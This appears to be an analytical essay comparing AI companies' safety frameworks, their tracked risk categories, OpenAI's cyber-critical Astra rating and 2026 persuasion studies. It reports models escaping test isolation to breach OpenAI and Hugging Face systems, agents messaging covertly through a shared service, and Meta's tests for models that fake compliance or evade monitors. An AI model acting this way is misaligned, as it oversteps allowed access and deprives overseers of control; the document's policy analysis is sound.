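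The clearest addition is cyber offence. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for it, but the compliance framework sets tiers for evaluating models against each of its risk categories, including this one. The law seems to have produced a commitment that the company had not made on its own, or at least not in its main policy. The announcement doesn't say whether reaching a tier can stop a release.

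It also does not mention manipulation, although Anthropic signed the EU Code. The company may cover manipulation in its documents for the AI Office, but does not seem to regard it as one of the main catastrophic risks. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a law under which developers would have to test for four risks and answer to a government agency. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists them as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control and AI that automates its own research.

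Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition increased. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy and a newer document that they name as their framework for complying with SB 53, so this protection may depend on which document contains the commitment. The law requires a company to follow its SB 53 framework, but it is less clear whether the law also covers promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

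### Meta adds loss of control

Meta published version 2 of its framework on 7 April 2026 and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It kept the cyber, chemical and biological categories and added two outcomes under loss of control. In the first, the company can no longer judge whether an AI system is safe before deploying it, because new abilities appear faster than staff can test them or because the system behaves differently in tests. In the second, the company can no longer monitor the system in operation, because the system disables its monitors or learns to avoid them.

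Neither outcome is itself a catastrophe, although Meta usually starts with the catastrophe it wants to prevent. Meta explains that many routes to catastrophe involve the same few failures of control, and that nobody can list all the harms that might follow. It assumes that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize" if people could not regain control.

This is a sensible way to handle a poorly understood risk, but Meta doesn't apply the same reasoning to manipulation. One could argue that a population unable to form its own opinions would also eventually suffer catastrophic harm. Meta says only that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and that it handles these through other processes. It doesn't name persuasion as one of these harms.

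Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. The first covers basic abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or carrying out a hidden side task without doing the main task much worse. A model that passes any of these checks moves on to harder tests, including whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta and whether it can recognise a test and reliably change its behaviour to look compliant without the monitors noticing.

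Meta also measures whether a model tends to misbehave, and gives example limits for models that have the basic abilities. A model should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. These limits look lenient. If the Agent Misalignment score is the share of trials in which a model acts harmfully, one that did so in half of them would still pass. Meta calls the numbers illustrative and combines them with other evidence.

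Meta rates a model high or critical if it could substantially contribute to one of these outcomes. As with every category in the framework, Meta can't deploy the model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, so loss of control can block a release. Meta changed its response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but the first version also allowed a release once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

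Meta left out several related dangers because it thinks nobody can test for them well enough yet. These include a model stealing its own weights, acquiring money or computers, or copying itself, and humans gradually losing oversight as organisations come to depend on AI. Self-replication was among the first risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind listed, but a model capable of it would still not automatically cross a threshold at Meta.

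Nuclear and radiological weapons are on the same list of "emerging" risks. Meta gave no reason for this in 2025, but now says that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which a model can't supply. Meta also added physical autonomy to the list, such as a model that directs a swarm of drones to attack people. None of these risks can block a release under the framework, and Meta has committed only to further research.

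Large-scale fraud was already on Meta's list as Cyber 3, but version 2 expands the description to include extortion and gives the example of a model that runs tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts to find victims and win their trust. Meta will identify what currently limits criminals and test whether a model removes those limits. Fraud is the only kind of manipulation in Meta's framework for which a high rating can block a release.

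Meta's choices are closer to California's list than to the EU's. Both SB 53 and Meta name unsupervised theft by deception and loss of control, but not political manipulation. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code, and it adopted California's figure of 10^26 operations as one way to identify a frontier model. These similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence, although Meta doesn't say that the law determined its categories, and it treats nuclear weapons differently than the law does.

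### How Meta tests a model before publishing its weights

Version 2 has much clearer rules for open weights than Meta's first framework did. When Meta tests a hosted model's safeguards, it assumes attackers can only send the model requests. For an open-weight model, or one that customers can fine-tune, it also considers attackers who retrain the model. Meta promises to train a model in dangerous subjects before publishing its weights, to find the upper limit of its abilities, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

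Meta's cyber tests, for example, start with simple hacking puzzles, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If its success rate reaches 75% in any category of puzzle, Meta provisionally rates the model high and will not deploy it until Meta has run more realistic tests. The threshold is easy to reach because one success in ten attempts counts as solving a puzzle. A model that succeeds on 13% of attempts at each puzzle will reach 75% if its attempts are independent.

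In the realistic tests, signs of high risk include breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms and producing a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Meta runs the tests separately for each kind of deployment and adds fine-tuning when it plans to publish the weights, so the same model could be moderate risk as a hosted service and high risk as an open release.

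A high rating is also much harder to lower for an open model. Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when attackers use common tricks. Even a hosted model could meet the second threshold and still give many dangerous answers. For an open model, Meta would have to show that the refusals survive retraining, which gpt-oss's refusals did not.

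Loss of control fits these rules less well. Meta expects cyber and biological disasters to come mostly from people misusing a released model, but it considers loss of control about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including internal use. Yet its second loss-of-control outcome is that Meta can no longer monitor a model in operation. Meta gives up that ability as soon as it publishes a model's weights, even if the model does nothing to evade or disable monitoring.

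## 2025 to 2026: thresholds crossed in biology and cyber, and new evidence on persuasion

While companies were revising their lists, some of their hosted models began to reach thresholds in biology and cybersecurity. These were the first public cases at Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Date | Model | Threshold | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons: not ruled out | Better results on weapons-related tests than earlier models, but no proof of dangerous uplift | Release under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards |
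| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | High in biology and chemistry: treated as reached | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm | Release with High safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity: treated as reached | No definitive evidence; OpenAI acted as a precaution | Release with added cyber safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical in cybersecurity: not ruled out | Early internal tests and expert opinion | Pauses in parts of its development |
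| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical in cybersecurity: reached | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Release within days, with limits on advanced cyber use |

### Precautionary ratings

Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help someone with basic technical training make a CBRN weapon, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had this capability, but it applied ASL-3 while it continued testing.

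OpenAI took the same approach two months later. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it had already set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) later cited those plans as a precedent. In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though new models could also pose a High risk in cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

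These ratings are weak evidence that the models were dangerous, because each company acted when its tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. They are better evidence that tracking a risk category can change what a company does, since both companies added the safeguards they had promised at that threshold.

The biology rating still leads to useful work a year later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on a later OpenAI model in the three weeks before its release in November 2026. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability. But with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, so one of the two layers of protection was close to useless. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request in that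 test. The filters had blocked those requests throughout, so customers would probably have been safe even with the early version.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running a cyber test called ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The models got past their isolation controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

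An internal research model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company did not plan to release was mainly responsible for the escape. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how it happened. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that supplies software components. They also reached the internet through this service, which became unstable and went down on 4 July. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

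OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026). The escape was one of at least three in three weeks, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red line. By one description, a Critical model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on "hardened" systems from only a general goal. The agents came fairly close to this, though it is debatable whether the systems they broke into were hardened. OpenAI evidently thought the agents fell short, because it later called Astra its first Critical model.

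The breach also exposed a gap in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Its rule on misaligned models with High cyber ability covers large-scale internal use but contains much less about models that staff are only testing. OpenAI had to treat models escaping their operators' control mainly as a cybersecurity problem, because most of the old autonomy category was still on its research list. The attack on Hugging Face did depend partly on cyber skill, but a model with the same skill that stayed within its instructions would not have carried it out.

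### The August warning and the pauses

A month after the breach, OpenAI tested Astra, a model not involved in it. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, and it published the warning the next day. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and protected the model's weights more strongly. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

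OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work on Astra.

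OpenAI also introduced much closer monitoring. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or short piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI expects staff to stop the work if an alert suggests a serious security violation and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, a substantial amount and good evidence that OpenAI was doing more than relabelling its existing precautions.

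In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment, but did not say whether it would change the list of tracked categories. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. The basic design does date from then, but OpenAI had chosen the current list and the criteria behind it only 16 months earlier.

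Anthropic responded that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Neither company stopped developing stronger models.

There was some doubt about who at OpenAI would apply the framework. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July. But OpenAI said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

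### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and announced the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

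The most direct evidence came from work led by human experts. Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page, even though the browser was designed to contain such attacks. It also combined several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

These abilities are very serious, but the published examples do not quite show that they meet the Critical definition, which requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems without human help. OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system in detail. It may have had more evidence that it preferred not to publish, or decided that waiting for more examples would be reckless. Either way, this rating had a stronger basis than the earlier ones, because OpenAI was no longer relying on its inability to rule the danger out.

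### Release with limits

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, two days after the rating. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported the release the following day, less than a month after the first warning.

OpenAI restricted only the most advanced cyber uses. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) and OpenAI's announcement, a small group of testers got access first, and other vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with stricter refusals and monitors that could interrupt a task.

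OpenAI reported these results for the safeguards:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for forbidden cyber help refused when users try to trick the model | 59% | 91.5% |
| Trials in which the model tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

OpenAI based the second test on the Hugging Face breach and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. The improvement is large, but filters, account checks and later investigation still had to catch the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse. The test results for misbehaviour are also easier to trust when people can follow a model's reasoning, but InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that, according to the system card, Astra's chain of thought had become substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI was relying on reading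 that chain of thought as one of its protections.

The limits also suited OpenAI commercially. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company considered sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. The safety reason can still be true, since defenders do benefit from finding flaws before attackers, but the commercial interest helps explain why OpenAI looked for a way to release the model instead of withholding it.

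Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to lower Astra's score to Medium before releasing it, but under version 2 it only had to judge the safeguards sufficient. So even the highest rating in a tracked category now leads to a delay and conditions, and the company decides when it has met them.

### How this compares with version 2

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any of its models reached Critical. This was a forecast rather than a promise, but readers would have expected new rules to come first. Instead, OpenAI announced the rewrite after it had started to suspect that Astra was Critical, and then rated and released the model under the April 2025 text.

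The order matters because version 2 contains little guidance on Critical models. It gives many examples of safeguards that would meet the High standard. For Critical, the main instruction is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified an adequate standard, and the update would have been the obvious place to specify one.

OpenAI instead described its standard in the blog post that announced the rating. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI set no minimum refusal rate or maximum detection time, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra passed narrowly or by a wide margin.

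Whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt depends on when Astra reached the Critical threshold. If it did so on 1 September, OpenAI had its safeguards ready and did not need to halt. If Astra was already Critical on 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped all development of it until the standard existed. OpenAI stopped parts of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

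OpenAI was less cautious here than in its earlier cases. When it couldn't rule out High in biology, it treated the model as High and applied everything that rating required. This time it couldn't rule out Critical in cybersecurity, and it applied many of the protections but did not halt all work. This is defensible because some of the continuing work tested the safeguards, and stopping everything could have delayed them. But the choice shows how much the framework's strictest rule depends on when OpenAI makes its decision.

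### Whether a new framework has appeared

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include a new Model Spec and a new system for stopping AI workloads, but no Preparedness Framework.

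OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the same three tracked categories as in April 2025: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement abilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and rated Astra High in self-improvement as well. OpenAI released the two models eleven weeks after its first Critical rating.

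OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, is the nearest thing to a replacement. It organises safeguards by the stage a model has reached instead of by the kind of harm. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. When staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so alignment and filters matter more. After release, OpenAI also investigates users. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

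These rules address the weakness that the Hugging Face breach exposed, and they apply to a model whatever its rating in any one category. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. The need for this had become clear on 20 September, when an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work.

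OpenAI did not use the document to widen its list of misuse risks. The filters for internal use cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. After release, OpenAI looks for people involved in either abuse, attempts to copy its models, and misbehaviour by the models. An accident has in effect made loss of control central to OpenAI's safety work again, but political manipulation has not regained that position.

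### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons several months before Astra. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, and the company had announced no release rule for the cyber tiers in its legal compliance framework. Its managers therefore most likely decided on the limits without relying on any published threshold.

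Anthropic held back a leading model even though no rule required it to, which shows that a company can act on risks it doesn't track. Its limits on access were at least as strict as OpenAI's on Astra. But outsiders could not have predicted from Anthropic's policy when it would impose such limits or what would have to change before it lifted them. With Astra, they could at least compare OpenAI's evidence with a definition it had published in advance.

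The case offers little reassurance about persuasion. Security researchers can prove that an unknown flaw is real by exploiting it, and the software's owners then have an urgent reason to ask for time to fix it. A company with an unusually persuasive model might not test for persuasion, and if it did, the finding would be less clear-cut.

### Persuasion experiments in 2026

Researchers ran large persuasion experiments in 2026, with mixed results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

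This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had when it rated GPT-4o, because Hackenburg and colleagues used expert competitors and measured an action that required people to give something up. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, performance like this would be above Medium, but the High level is worded too vaguely to tell whether it would qualify.

The result makes it easier for persuasion to pass the net new test. A group in 2021 could hire canvassers, but it could not hire unlimited numbers of them at very low cost or find one three times as good as a professional.

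The study makes severe economic harm somewhat more plausible but does not demonstrate it. A persuasive model that cheated each victim out of $2,000 would need 100 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses, about the minimum for severe economic harm under OpenAI's definition. Charitable donations in an experiment are weak evidence of whether that could happen, since banks, police and news reports would all hinder a scam that size.

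Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower and more worrying kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point after eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

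OpenAI had worried in early 2025 that its tests missed this kind of long exposure. The new result suggests that long exposure is not dangerous in itself. However, the chatbot argued only when the subject arose, so some people may have heard few of its arguments. A company determined to manipulate its users could be more aggressive, though that would also make the manipulation easier to notice.

The covert result is reassuring about severity but not conclusive. If half of a country's voters used such a chatbot and each moved by one point, the average across all voters would move by half a point. That could matter in a very close election, although people can change their view of one policy without changing their vote. The open conversation has a far larger effect, but someone running a campaign would still have to get people to talk to an AI that they can see is trying to persuade them. In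 OpenAI's own 2024 voice experiment, most of the effect of an AI conversation had disappeared after a week.

The study also shows why a new method need not produce a net new harm. The test concerns outcomes, and a political campaign in 2021 could probably have moved opinion by one point with ordinary advertising, even though nobody could then make an assistant that millions of people consulted every day covertly argue for a position. The 21-point result is a better candidate, if the effect lasts and someone can reproduce it cheaply across a large population.

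Google DeepMind studied manipulation specifically, meaning attempts to trick people into harmful choices by exploiting their emotions or weaknesses. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a baseline without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model that steered them without such instructions. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again and asked participants to make a choice, such as how to invest in a simulated market or which dietary supplement they preferred.

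The models used manipulative tactics most often when explicitly told to. They were least effective on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. A company therefore can't test a model on investments and assume that the result holds for elections or medicine.

These findings weaken the objection that persuasion is too hard to measure to be tracked, because Google DeepMind has released the materials for others to repeat the studies and uses the same methods to test models against its manipulation threshold. They do less to settle whether the harm is severe. Health is one of the few areas where manipulation could directly kill many people, but the models were least effective at manipulating people there, and preferring the wrong supplement in a study is very different from refusing a vaccine in an epidemic. Google DeepMind warns that behaviour in the laboratory may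 not predict behaviour outside it, and is still working out how to study deeply held beliefs ethically.

The studies are also less informative than Hackenburg's about whether the harm is net new. A baseline without AI can show that a model changes people's choices, but to show that the harm is new, researchers would need to compare the model with a skilled human manipulator and estimate the cost of using each on a million people.

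## Why biology and cyber remained the grounds for withholding weights

Better persuasion experiments have not led OpenAI to change its main list of risks. In November 2026 the company still rated its new models only for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Meta's list is longer but still omits political persuasion. Both companies justify their choices with the inclusion tests that Meta introduced in February 2025, but neither has published how it judged each risk against each test.

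### Six risks and five tests

OpenAI's version of the tests is stricter than Meta's because it quantifies severity and makes measurability a separate test. A plain reading of its wording gives roughly the results below. "Autonomy" here means a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources. It excludes AI research automation, which OpenAI tracks.

| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Verdict |
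|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes: a novice gets expert help with a known pathogen | Mostly: knowledge is easy to test, but laboratory trials are slow | Yes: a pandemic could kill millions | Yes: a novice in 2021 had no such help | Yes: nobody can recall a disease that has spread | Include: it passes every test |
| Cyber | Yes: a model automates attacks | Yes: testers can watch a model break into a system | Yes, if critical systems or many companies fail together | Yes: a model is far cheaper and faster than human hackers | Yes: victims feel it at once, though they can repair much of it | Include: immediate harm is enough |
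| Nuclear | Doubtful: a model can't supply fissile material | No: much of the expertise is classified | Yes | Doubtful: the same people still lack the material | Yes | Leave out for now: companies can't test it properly |
| Autonomy | Yes, but the route from self-copying to mass harm is vague | Partly: testers can measure separate skills but not a real escape | Unclear: it depends on what the copies do | Yes: no software in 2021 could plan its own survival | Probably: someone would have to find every copy | Study further: the threat model is immature |
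| Scaled fraud | Yes: a model runs scams from start to finish | Partly: testers can measure single steps | Only in an extreme case | Yes: a model makes each scam much cheaper | No: losses build up slowly, and banks can return some of the money | Leave out on a strict reading, though Meta includes it |
| Persuasion | Yes: a model runs a mass campaign or manipulates its overseers | Partly: experiments show changes of opinion but not the damage from a campaign | Only in an extreme case: political harm does not count by itself | Yes: a small group could match a state's campaign | Doubtful: the harm is slow and usually reversible | Leave out on a strict reading; study further on a generous one |

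Biology and cyber are the strongest grounds for withholding weights on any reasonable reading, while the verdicts on other risk categories depend much more on judgement. Nuclear weapons do not qualify, for reasons unrelated to how much damage they do.

Autonomy is a weak ground for withholding weights partly because of how OpenAI defined the category. OpenAI counts self-replication only if the model could cause severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that survived by hacking into other people's servers would therefore fall under cyber, which leaves few dangerous cases under autonomy. If a model did reach this level, OpenAI plans to make autonomy a tracked category, so the rules would apply only after a model had the capability.

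### Where the tests strain

Companies can repair much of the damage from a cyber attack by restoring files from backups and fixing the flaw. Cyber passes the last test only because Meta and OpenAI count harm that is either immediate or irreversible. Biology passes because its harm can be irreversible. A pandemic takes weeks to spread, but OpenAI expects that a highly dangerous new agent could kill millions of people, with few safeguards in society to stop it.

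Fraud meets neither condition, yet Meta's list includes scams that use fake accounts and long conversations to win victims' trust. Speed therefore can't explain why the list includes fraud but not political persuasion. A likelier explanation is that investigators can add up stolen money, while nobody agrees on how much harm a manipulated election does. If someone used the same methods to change votes, no outcome in Meta's framework would cover it.

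Meta could make its list consistent by dropping scams or by adding influence campaigns. Dropping scams would be a mistake, since they already do serious damage and AI makes them cheaper to run. The better conclusion is that the test for speed is too crude, because it is meant to exclude harms that people can deal with once they appear, and a slow harm can still be hard to stop.

### Whether the tests decided the lists

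At most, the tests explain why biology and cyber stayed on the lists when other risks were dropped. They can't explain how the two got there, because OpenAI tracked both in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, well before Meta published any tests.

The tests are also not the only way to arrive at this list. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, G42 named only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, which is Meta's list without chemical weapons. Amazon and Microsoft both listed CBRN weapons, cyber operations and some form of automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA named manipulation. If the tests were the main reason for the list, companies that did not use them should have produced more varied lists.

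Companies that did use them should also have tracked the same risks, but in 2025 only OpenAI tracked self-improvement and only Meta included large-scale fraud.

### Ease of measurement

Companies may have kept the risks they knew how to test. For biology, they can give models questions written by experts and compare the scores with those of specialists. METR lists assessments of biological risk by RAND, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, including trials of how much a model helps novices. Cyber is easier still to test, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. In support of this explanation, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list partly because it could not study them without classified information.

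But biology and cyber risks are harder to measure than this suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks "can be challenging", and the Forum had said the same about biology a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their stricter biology safeguards before they could tell whether their models had crossed the threshold. Poor measurement made both companies more cautious about biology, but it led OpenAI to drop the persuasion category.

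Persuasion is in some ways easier to test than biological risk. Researchers can recruit thousands of people, let a model argue with half of them and see whose opinions change. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a real pathogen and a real target. Researchers can't easily show that a change of opinion leads to a catastrophe, but biology has a similar gap between answering questions well and carrying out an attack.

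Difficulty of measurement is probably only part of the explanation. If it were the main obstacle, OpenAI should have put persuasion on its research list in 2025 and reconsidered as the experiments improved in 2026, but it has done neither in its main framework.

### What governments test for

Governments also pay more attention to biology and cyber. Since June 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has led unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Meta's first framework covered the same three areas.

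However, Meta published that framework four months before CAISI got its brief, and OpenAI's revision also came before it, so the government's choice can't have caused either list. It may have helped to keep them in place, though. A company that tests for biological risk can compare its results with those of a government laboratory, and officials may know about threats that the company does not. Meta notes that for some catastrophic risks it will "necessarily" need to work with government officials. OpenAI also takes feedback from the US government when it decides which risks to track.

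Companies get less of this help with persuasion risks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing information on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, which he called a critical gap. Biological risks get more support in Congress. In a letter on AI policy, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that AI could give terrorists step-by-step instructions for biological weapons.

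The best evidence of government influence comes from Europe, where officials had different priorities. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft of the EU's code of practice. The draft had changed tests for disinformation and threats to democracy from mandatory to optional. OpenAI therefore dropped persuasion when it had less reason to expect a regulator to require it. The final Code did require companies to address manipulation, which then appeared in OpenAI's compliance document.

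Governments can add a risk to a company's list, but they have had less success making it a reason to withhold a model. OpenAI published no levels for manipulation and still prefers to monitor it after release.

### Copying between companies

The companies have borrowed from each other. In footnotes to version 2, OpenAI credits Meta for the tests and Anthropic for the reports it writes on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Microsoft's scale for CBRN weapons uses the same four level names as OpenAI's 2023 scale, and much of the content matches. For example, both describe a Medium model as one that helps an expert with a known threat.

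The industry's own guidance made such borrowing easier. Days after Meta published its framework, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) named CBRN and advanced cyber risks as the kind of risks that frameworks typically address. In June, the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described an emerging consensus on including CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, but noted that methods for assessing autonomy were still evolving. By February 2026, every Forum member's framework named cyber as a key risk.

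Between November 2024 and May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published three issue briefs specifically on biology and one on cyber defence, but none on persuasion. A company writing its first framework could therefore find published advice on biology but would have had to work out an approach to persuasion mostly by itself.

Copying better explains why the lists are similar than why they include these particular risks. *All the labs AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had settled on basically the same three areas: biology, cyber and automated AI development. They might have copied each other, or they might have consulted the same experts and found the same dangers. On persuasion, developers have not all copied each other. Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025, and neither OpenAI nor Meta has followed it in its main framework.

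OpenAI may have copied the omission of persuasion from Meta. Three weeks after Meta's framework came out, OpenAI first said that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. But it also had its own reasons to be unhappy with its tests. A draft of OpenAI's revision from before 3 February 2025 would show whether it had already decided to omit persuasion, but none is public.

### Commercial and political interest

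Some critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn suspected a commercial motive. Gary Marcus pointed to OpenAI's reported plans for a social media platform, which he saw as a step towards selling private data. A persuasive model is also useful for selling products, teaching or keeping users in a conversation. By contrast, very few legitimate customers need help with a dangerous pathogen, so a company loses little revenue by refusing.

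Mowshowitz made a broader version of this complaint about version 2. He thought every precaution in it made good business sense anyway, and saw no sign of OpenAI accepting a commercial loss for safety.

Cyber is the best evidence against a simple commercial explanation. Finding software flaws is one of the most valuable things a model can do, and the same skill makes it a better programmer. OpenAI still kept cyber among its tracked risk categories, and in 2026 it paused some of its most important training because of cyber risk.

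OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement fits the commercial explanation better. AI that speeds up AI research is extremely valuable to the company, and a High rating there requires only better security, not the safeguards against misuse that a High rating in biology or cyber requires. OpenAI can therefore track self-improvement without losing much in sales.

Fear of legal liability may also keep lists of tracked risks short. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, new laws increasingly use safety frameworks to hold companies to account. Each extra category becomes a commitment that a regulator might enforce. But that is a reason to leave out any risk, and it doesn't explain why companies left out persuasion in particular.

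Politics might explain why the frameworks track biological weapons but not persuasion. A company that tests persuasion has to decide which opinions to test, and someone will object to almost any choice. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that AI's persuasive abilities in politics were "still a contested issue". Tests for biological weapons face no comparable opposition. There is no direct evidence that this influenced OpenAI or Meta, and the claim that commercial interests did so also rests mostly on suspicion.

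### What would settle it

OpenAI probably holds the best evidence of why it removed persuasion from its tracked categories. In its 2023 framework, it promised to record decisions about changes to the framework for its board and staff, so a record of this one should exist. A serious attempt in that record to apply the five tests would support the company's explanation, while a discussion of lost sales or the US government's priorities would support its critics.

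The next revision of the Preparedness Framework will provide more accessible evidence. If measurement was the obstacle, persuasion should at least be added to the research list because of the 2026 experiments. If legal pressure matters most, OpenAI will probably leave persuasion in its compliance document and change it only when regulators ask. If OpenAI keeps the 2025 wording without a fuller explanation, it will be harder to believe that the tests decided the matter.

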